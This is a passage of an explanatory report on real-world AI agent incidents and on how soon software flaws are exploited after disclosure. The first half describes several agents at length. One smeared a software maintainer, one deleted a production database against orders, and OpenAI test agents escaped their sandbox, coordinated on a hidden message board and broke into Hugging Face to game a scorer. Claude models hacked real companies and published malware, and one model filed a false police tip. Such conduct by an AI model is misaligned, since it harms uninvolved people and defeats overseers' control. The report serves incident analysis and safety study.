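In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, the same personal agent that the tampered Cline release installed. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

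In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every contribution, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh reads it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

Six days after the post, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

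The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". OpenClaw agents can edit these files themselves, and the operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared.

Nobody has proved that the agent acted alone. The post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night, which Shambaugh regards as good evidence of autonomy. But the same pattern could have followed a single instruction typed by a human. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything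 the agent was doing.

The closest behaviour to the MJ Rathbun case in Anthropic's tests is probably from one run, where Gemini 2.5 Flash emailed every employee about Kyle's affair. In both cases, an agent tried to damage the reputation of a person who stood in its way. But nobody is known to have threatened MJ Rathbun with replacement, and it had plenty of harmless options, such as moving on to another project. Anthropic had found that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. If MJ Rathbun did act alone, the real case was worse than the test in that respect, although the agent's personality file probably contributed.

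The harm was real but limited. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article. Shambaugh thinks he contained the damage because he already knew how such agents worked and quickly published his own account. The agent apologized and didn't attack anyone else.

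### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, its agent reportedly deleted a production database that was in live use. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues record the result as real data loss. They note that the agent was working on a task the user had given it and ran several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one.

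The Replit incident doesn't look much like the blackmail test. There is no sign that anyone had threatened to replace the agent or that it had a goal that conflicted with the user's. In both cases, the AI failed to follow a direct instruction, but in the blackmail test models often reasoned their way to the harmful act, whereas the Replit agent may simply have made a mistake.

The public usually has too little evidence to tell whether an AI agent's harmful action was a mistake or a deliberate choice. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need the agent's activity logs, including its prompts and reasoning, and details of its tools. Public incident databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive.

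Tests of careless destruction resemble the Replit case more closely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic report, gives rates of destructive behavior in programming tasks of 18 to 25 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. The testers had supplied the opening of the model's response, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. Ezell and colleagues cite another real-world case, from 2024, in which an agent with access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left it unusable.

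### Which behaviors have a counterpart?

| Behavior in tests | Publicly documented case in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Blackmail to avoid replacement | None known |
| Leaking an employer's secrets to serve a goal | None known |
| Blocking a rescue so that someone dies | None known |
| Secretly sabotaging work the model objects to | None known |
| Attacking the reputation of someone in the way | The software maintainer, if the agent acted alone |
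| Destroying data or systems against the user's wishes | Replit, and the 2024 case |
| Knowingly giving a wrong label | Possibly, in Lynch and colleagues' own work |

The last row is there because Lynch and colleagues first noticed the problem outside the labeling experiment, when they were using a Claude model to grade fictional transcripts that they actually needed graded. The model had mislabeled some transcripts in which other Claude models refused to go ahead with harmful experiments.

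A lack of known cases is weaker evidence of absence for blackmail and sabotage than for database deletion. A missing database is hard to overlook, but a blackmail victim has good reason to keep quiet, and sabotage is most effective when it goes unnoticed.

Many public cases are failures without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 38 in which a system built on generative AI took the harmful action itself, and 34 of those did real harm. As with attacks, the share is high mostly because people are more likely to report cases that did harm.

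Monitoring by developers could give a better idea of how often harmful behaviours occur. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and found no overtly malicious actions. A rate just below that limit would mean almost 100 cases per million completions.

Models have also damaged outside systems during evaluations, but Anthropic thinks the behavior in its own cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

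## When does a safety test itself become an incident?

A safety test becomes an incident when it harms someone who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four tests in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems. No criminal directed any of these models, and OpenAI had never planned to release the one most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

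### Warnings in May and June

AI companies test whether new models can hack so that they know which safeguards to build. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent attacks a piece of software and retrieves a hidden flag to prove the attack worked. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI also ran them without some of the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the most they could do.

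The problem began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server on 12 May, asking other agents for it. Agents that were supposed to be working alone gradually came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way through the server to the internet.

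People at OpenAI noticed parts of this, as a technical report that OpenAI published the same day shows:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
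- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it, closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, but their colleagues had identified the board eight days earlier.

Agents were also using strangers' accounts well before July. On 13 May, one agent used a Hugging Face user's access token, already exposed online, to search for a file. On 26 May, others used six such tokens and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later break-in. But if unauthorized use of an account counts as a violation, the first effect on outsiders dates to May.

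### The July break-in

On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks set up a new message board and found another way to the internet. Two days later, one of them posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which it had found in public. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, using previously unknown flaws in how the company processed datasets. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to parts of several server clusters.

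By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They obtained credentials for its cloud services and internal messaging, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data, including files for another hacking benchmark. They also posted some of the private data in public datasets on the site.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or apps on its platform, and it had checked that its published software was clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI's customers' data was not affected.

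Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. It thought the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open model, and reported the case to law enforcement. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead.

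OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

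The attack affected other outsiders too. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, but did not compromise Modal's own platform.

### What were the agents after?

OpenAI first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Three researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined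 the attack.

The agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of setting up the July message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would reject a flag unless the agent had obtained it through the intended weakness. So they looked for ways to make cheating pass as legitimate work, and hoped to learn from records on Hugging Face how the scorer checked this.

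OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. Any agent that had simply submitted its flag would have passed.

METR's explanation fits these facts better than the idea that the agents were stealing answers. In its August account, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. But it also acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of how they thought the scorer worked.

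Agents mostly used the board to discuss tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but 93 percent of those discussed, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the tasks were probably impossible because the weakness the agent had to use couldn't be exploited. The main model had been trained to be persistent, and agents that had longer to work were more likely to join the board.

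Difficulty explains why agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they attacked a company. Many recognized that the attack went beyond their task. In one example that OpenAI published, an agent held back because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined.

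METR's inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The researchers couldn't question the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that a note marks any removal important to the conclusions. Readers on the discussion site LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argued that an inquiry on these terms wasn't really independent. One also wanted ExploitGym retired because so many of its tasks are impossible.

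The finding about motive is still fairly well supported. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts as well as the messages, and the agents' actions match their stated reasons. METR estimates that most activity on the board between 9 July and the start of the attack was about getting a cheat past the scorer.

### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, spread over six runs. In each incident, Claude had broken into a different organization's systems.

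All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that Claude had also deleted records. In every run, Claude eventually recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped because of this. It assumed that a reachable company with the right name must be part of the exercise.

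Claude Mythos 5 read that staff at its fictional target regularly installed a package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. Claude published a malicious package under that name. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages automatically. One firm leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the firm's live database.

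Mythos 5 spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, so it had plenty of time to reconsider. At one point it looked for money to buy a phone number. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it was using was simulated. It based this partly on the computers showing the year as 2026, although that was the correct year.

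The third model was an unreleased one that Anthropic used for research. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it elsewhere. It ran experiments to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of it. After scanning about 9,000 possible targets, it broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. When it recognized a real company's name, it declared the company off limits and stopped.

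Anthropic initially took this as a hopeful sign because the newest of the three models had behaved best. But its good behavior may have been luck. When researchers replayed the transcript from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't abandon its task and broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Finding seven bad runs among so many transcripts doesn't show how often Claude would attack someone when a test goes wrong in this way, because most of the transcripts came from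 work in which it had little opportunity or reason to do so.

### The false police tip

Some of the actions Anthropic disclosed on 9 October came from a much more ordinary task. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

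Claude wrote in the form that it might have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

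A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic also described cases in which Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data that a site charged for. The company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

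The police tip weakens Anthropic's earlier reassurance that the behavior in its hacking incidents is unlikely in ordinary use. Nobody had told Haiku to attack anything. It failed in a different way, by inventing evidence to complete a pointless task, but this could still have wasted detectives' time or misled a murder investigation.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's description of what happened covers all the facts. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests rather than in the models' dispositions. OpenAI called its models' actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks.

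There is a good case for Anthropic's original view. Its models didn't have to break out of anything, because they already had internet access. The prompt gave them false information, and hacking exercises often include realistic targets. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still held this view after the fourth case came out, and concluded that the model simply believed what it had been told.

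Anthropic had changed its mind by then. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment describes the alignment problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

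The most persuasive evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment at about 1 percent of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. It then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. So even if Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, that belief doesn't fully explain what it did.

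The case against Opus 4.7 is weaker. It correctly identified its target as real but treated the attack as allowed. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented that incident.

OpenAI accurately calls its agents "misaligned" because they got past barriers, used other people's credentials and often recognized that they were exceeding their task. But OpenAI also made operational mistakes when it let a run continue after the alert in June, restarted testing without understanding the message board and didn't apply its best monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, running models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software cut their tendency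 to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. METR didn't check either claim. If both are correct, the same models would have been far less dangerous in a different setup.

Better containment isn't enough on its own, because some tests need the internet. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured sandbox can't explain that case. It can't explain the police tip either.

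Some of the misalignment may also have begun as an operational mistake. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that it had trained the main model while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. To test whether flawed training can cause misalignment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments, most of which rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. It had misbehaved less before that training. This makes a connection between the errors in May and the break-in in July plausible, but doesn't prove that the errors caused it.

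Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address both kinds of cause. Testers must check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved and monitor runs as they happen. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. Better models help, but these precautions are still necessary. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

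### What these cases do to the six stages

The Hugging Face case skipped most of the six stages. A test at stage 1 became a successful break-in at stage 5, although no attacker had written a payload and the main model was never in a product. The break-in did harm, because agents copied private data and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators.

| Case | Furthest stage reached | Reason |
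|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 6 | Private data taken, servers rebuilt |
| Opus 4.7 | 6 | Data taken and records deleted at a real company |
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | 5, arguably 6 | Entered a security firm's live database |
| Anthropic's research model | 5 | Broke into outside systems and downloaded files |
| Early Opus 4.6 | 5 | Broke into outside systems, with few details public |
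| False police tip | 4 | Reached a live form, but a spam filter stopped it |

The police tip is a clear example of a near miss. The spam filter was independent of Claude, so the AI Incident Database would probably count the case as an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard.

The OECD monitor's entry on Anthropic's first three cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes a machine-written explanation that the models' malfunction directly caused unauthorized access. This claim is justified, unlike the similar one in the monitor's SearchLeak entry, because the systems accessed belonged to organizations that had no part in the test.

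A safety test runs on real computers, often connected to computers belonging to people who haven't agreed to the test. The same run can therefore produce both a red-team finding and an incident. For example, OpenAI learned that its models could break into a well-defended company when they broke into one.

These cases also make it harder to trust a tester's assurance that a finding hurt nobody. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it began, and Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August.

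## How soon after disclosure are weaknesses exploited?

Attackers exploit some software flaws before the public hears of them and others years afterwards. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, added 884 flaws to its list of those used by attackers in 2025. Attackers had used 29 percent of these by the day the flaw's CVE record was published, but another 36 percent were more than a year old before anyone noticed an attack. Criminals were slower to use indirect prompt injection, which researchers demonstrated in 2023. The best-documented malicious uses date from December 2025 onwards.

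Published averages for the time between disclosure and attack leave out every flaw that nobody is known to have attacked, which is the vast majority. A researcher about to publish a finding therefore can't use them directly to estimate how long defenders will have. A median of 80 days, for example, doesn't mean that a newly published flaw has an even chance of being attacked within 80 days.

### When the clock starts and stops

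Time-to-exploit can be measured from several events. For EchoLeak, these include Aim Security's private report to Microsoft in January 2025, the complete fix in May and publication in June. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures from the release of a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. In *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, matthewnichols (2024), a community manager at Google, defines a *zero-day* as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available and an *n-day* as one that they first exploit afterwards. When measured from the patch, an attack on a zero-day therefore has a negative time-to-exploit.

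VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE record, which it treats as a rough guide to when defenders learn of a flaw. Its researcher Patrick Garrity conceded in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws had been public before they had a CVE record. An attack on such a flaw before its record is published looks like an attack on a secret one.

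This may partly explain why counts of early attacks differ so much. Google Cloud counted 43 zero-days in business products in 2025, which it put at 48 percent of all zero-days that year, implying a total of about 90. VulnCheck counted 256 flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of the CVE record, but it also covers far more small products, such as WordPress plugins.

The first exploitation is harder to date than the disclosure. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, companies often don't disclose when an attack first happened, or give only a month or a quarter. When the date is vague, Mandiant assumes the latest plausible one, and it can't count attacks that nobody noticed. True delays are therefore probably shorter than Mandiant's figures.

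The measured delay also depends on which event counts as the first attack. In the Cline case, the injected bug report came 12 days before Khan's write-up, and users received the tampered software 8 days after it.

### The US government's list

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains a public catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, usually called KEV. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out three conditions for adding a flaw:

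- The flaw has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild.
- Affected organizations have something clear to do about it, such as installing an update.

CISA counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, including attempts on systems that turn out not to be vulnerable and on honeypots, which are machines that defenders set up as bait. A flaw can therefore be in the catalog without having harmed anyone. CISA doesn't count scanning, security research or the publication of proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack is possible, so a red-team finding alone can't put a flaw in the catalog. A KEV entry corresponds roughly to stage 4 of the six stages, or slightly below it if attackers have hit only honeypots.

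The catalog is poorly suited to many AI products. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so a flaw like EchoLeak doesn't easily meet the third condition. Most jailbreaks don't meet the first condition because they don't have CVE numbers.

VulnCheck's private list, also called KEV, is much longer than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the company added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck also runs "canaries", which are real vulnerable machines left exposed to see who attacks them. The canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

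### Mandiant's mean

Mandiant publishes the best-known series on time to exploit. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021. The mean fell to 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and 5 days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives a mean of −1 day for 2024. Kutscher (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*.

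Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. They do, but a negative mean doesn't show that the typical flaw is a zero-day. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, with delays of −30, −10, 1, 3 and 5 days from the patch. The mean is −6.2 days, close to Mandiant's figure for 2025, but the median is 1 day. The two flaws exploited before the patch make the mean negative, even though attackers exploited the other three only after it.

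In 2023 the mean was misleading in the other direction. Attackers exploited 97 of the 138 flaws Mandiant analyzed before a patch was available, so the median delay must have been negative. The mean was still 5 days because some of the other 41 flaws took much longer to be exploited. SC Media's headline applies the five days to zero-days, which is impossible under Mandiant's definition.

Mandiant's mean combines how often attackers find a flaw before its maker has fixed it with how quickly they attack once a patch is out. Only the second determines how long a company has to install an update. In Mandiant's results for 2023, attackers were most likely to start using an n-day (a flaw first exploited after its patch is released) within a month of the patch, and they had used nearly all the n-days in those results within six months.

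The series also depends on which attacks Mandiant sees. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) takes its metrics from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Organizations that call in Mandiant have probably faced more capable attackers than most organizations have, and capable attackers are more likely to have zero-days.

The same report also gives a median time of 22 seconds between one criminal group breaking into a network and a second group getting access to it, but this is not a time-to-exploit.

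### Rapid7's and VulnCheck's medians

Rapid7, another security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalog. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, according to its *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026). The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5, according to its *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026). The means are several times the medians because a few flaws took months to reach the list.

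Rapid7's headline, "the predictive window has collapsed", seems too strong for a 3.5-day fall in the median. The median may have fallen because CISA became quicker at adding flaws. Rapid7 also looks only at newly disclosed flaws with severity scores from 7 to 10, and a sample of new flaws contains few long delays because not enough time has passed.

Suppose attackers will eventually exploit seven flaws, 2, 5, 10, 30, 90, 200 and 400 days after disclosure. An analyst who stops counting at day 30 sees only the first four and gets a median of 7.5 days. An analyst who waits for all seven gets a median of 30 days. The attacks are the same, but the shorter wait makes them look faster. Recent years always have this problem more than older ones, because there has been less time for late attacks to appear. Rapid7's comparison is therefore fair only if Rapid7 gave the 2024 and 2025 flaws the same amount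 of time to be listed.

When VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of their CVE records, it shades the bars for recent periods and warns that they will grow. For its headline medians, it groups flaws by when evidence of an attack first appeared, so the medians include old flaws as well as new ones. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

| Time from CVE record to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
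|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median seems to have fallen largely because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of those added to the list, 30 percent in 2026 compared with 36 percent in 2025. The share that attackers had used within 31 days was almost the same in both periods, at 38 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The share of old flaws could fall without attackers working any faster, since the number of published CVEs rose 45 percent in six months and gave them many more new flaws to choose from.

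The three companies' results look contradictory until one compares what they measure.

| Company | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws in the sample | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First reported attack | Flaws it has tracked as exploited | Mean of about −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing in CISA's catalog | Newly disclosed and severe | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 (2025) |
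| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of an attack | New additions to its own list, of any age | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |

VulnCheck's figures are the most useful for deciding how fast to patch, because the company publishes the full distribution of delays and includes old flaws.

### Attacks on AI software

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) reports that 28 of the 495 flaws were in AI systems. The affected products include Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, and the personal agent OpenClaw. Many of the products are open-source programs that companies run on their own servers. Garrity says AI products are often easy targets for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over the internet.

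VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks on 10 of the 28. Attackers got in through two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows and agents. They collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to move on to other machines. Both flaws have 2026 CVE numbers, and VulnCheck had seen attacks on both by the time of its mid-year report, so the attacks can't have begun much more than half a year after disclosure. CISA had not listed either flaw, so Rapid7's method would miss both.

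AI products are among the ten categories that attackers target most, but Garrity doesn't list them among the categories exploited fastest. Those were security tools, developer tools, desktop applications and systems for managing employees' devices. He attributes the speed to how widely companies use these products and how much access they give an attacker. By that reasoning, attackers should exploit weaknesses in AI software sooner as more companies connect it to their data.

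### Why prompt injection took longer

The Langflow attackers exploited ordinary software flaws in a program used for AI, without needing to manipulate a model. Greshake and colleagues' 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection described a way to manipulate the model itself, and the ad-review scam that Unit 42 found using this technique dates from December 2025. Someone may have made money from the technique earlier without being noticed, but the gap between the paper and the scam is still much longer than VulnCheck's median.

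A CVE record covers one flaw in one product, whereas Greshake and colleagues described a general technique, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But several differences would make criminals slower to start using prompt injection.

One explanation is that attackers had little opportunity at first. In 2023 few assistants could read email from strangers, and fewer could spend money, so a successful injection would often have produced nothing worse than a strange answer. Zscaler's payment site makes sense only if some of its visitors are AI agents that can pay.

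The reward also matters. A criminal who takes over a Langflow server can start mining cryptocurrency the same day, and the keys he finds there may give him free use of expensive AI models. The exploit should also work much the same way on every server that has the flaw. Injected prompts are less predictable, and most of the models Zscaler tested on the payment site didn't pay.

Publication also helps attackers less when the product is a hosted assistant. After someone publishes a Langflow flaw, every owner has to install the update, and attackers can target those who haven't. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak for everyone when Aim described it, so attackers could learn the method from the description but couldn't use it as written.

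Meanwhile, criminals had other methods that worked. Of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 32 percent began with software exploits and 11 percent with phone calls in which the attacker posed as a colleague or the help desk.

If opportunity and reward explain the delay, attacks should come sooner when an agent can reach something valuable. The Cline case fits this, because the agent offered a route to the company's publishing tokens and the injected bug report arrived 38 days after Cline switched the agent on. One case can't establish a trend, but it suggests that future delays will depend more on what agents can reach than on how long researchers have known about the technique.

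### Does AI make attackers faster?

AI can write working exploits quickly, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in. It is much less clear that AI has shortened the usual time between disclosure and attack.

More exploit code is being written. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and exploits for same-year flaws rose 16.5 percent. Much of the growth came from AI-generated proof-of-concept code, some of which didn't work or was misleading.

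Publishing working exploit code may have little effect on how soon attacks begin. Mandiant found no consistent relationship in its 2023 data between the public release of an exploit and the first attack. Some attackers write their own exploits or buy them privately. Roughly a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

Garrity's count of early attacks is also evidence against a sharp acceleration. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 had been exploited within 31 days, close to his comparison figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. He also found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, about the same share as for other flaws. That result reflects which flaws attackers choose, though, rather than how fast they write exploits. Many of the 1,061 were also recent, so attackers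 had had little time to use them.

Kutscher likewise doesn't consider breaches in 2025 the direct result of AI. He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

However, VulnCheck counted 80 flaws that attackers first used between 1 and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in just the first half of 2026, so the rate nearly doubled. The increase is roughly what one would expect if AI were helping attackers work out what a new patch fixes and write an exploit within days. But the rate of exploitation on or before publication day fell slightly. If companies began publishing CVE records sooner, some attacks would have moved from the table's first row (on or before publication day) to its second (1 to 31 days after) even if attackers were no faster.

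Garrity concludes from the evidence so far that AI's effect on exploitation is "real but modest" and that others have exaggerated it. That is a fair reading of data that ends in June 2026, but he also expects more people to get access to models with strong hacking skills. AI is improving so fast that the time between disclosure and exploitation could change well before a half-yearly count shows it. CISA (2026) is already planning for that possibility. When it announced new patching rules that June, it warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

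### Can defenders patch in time?

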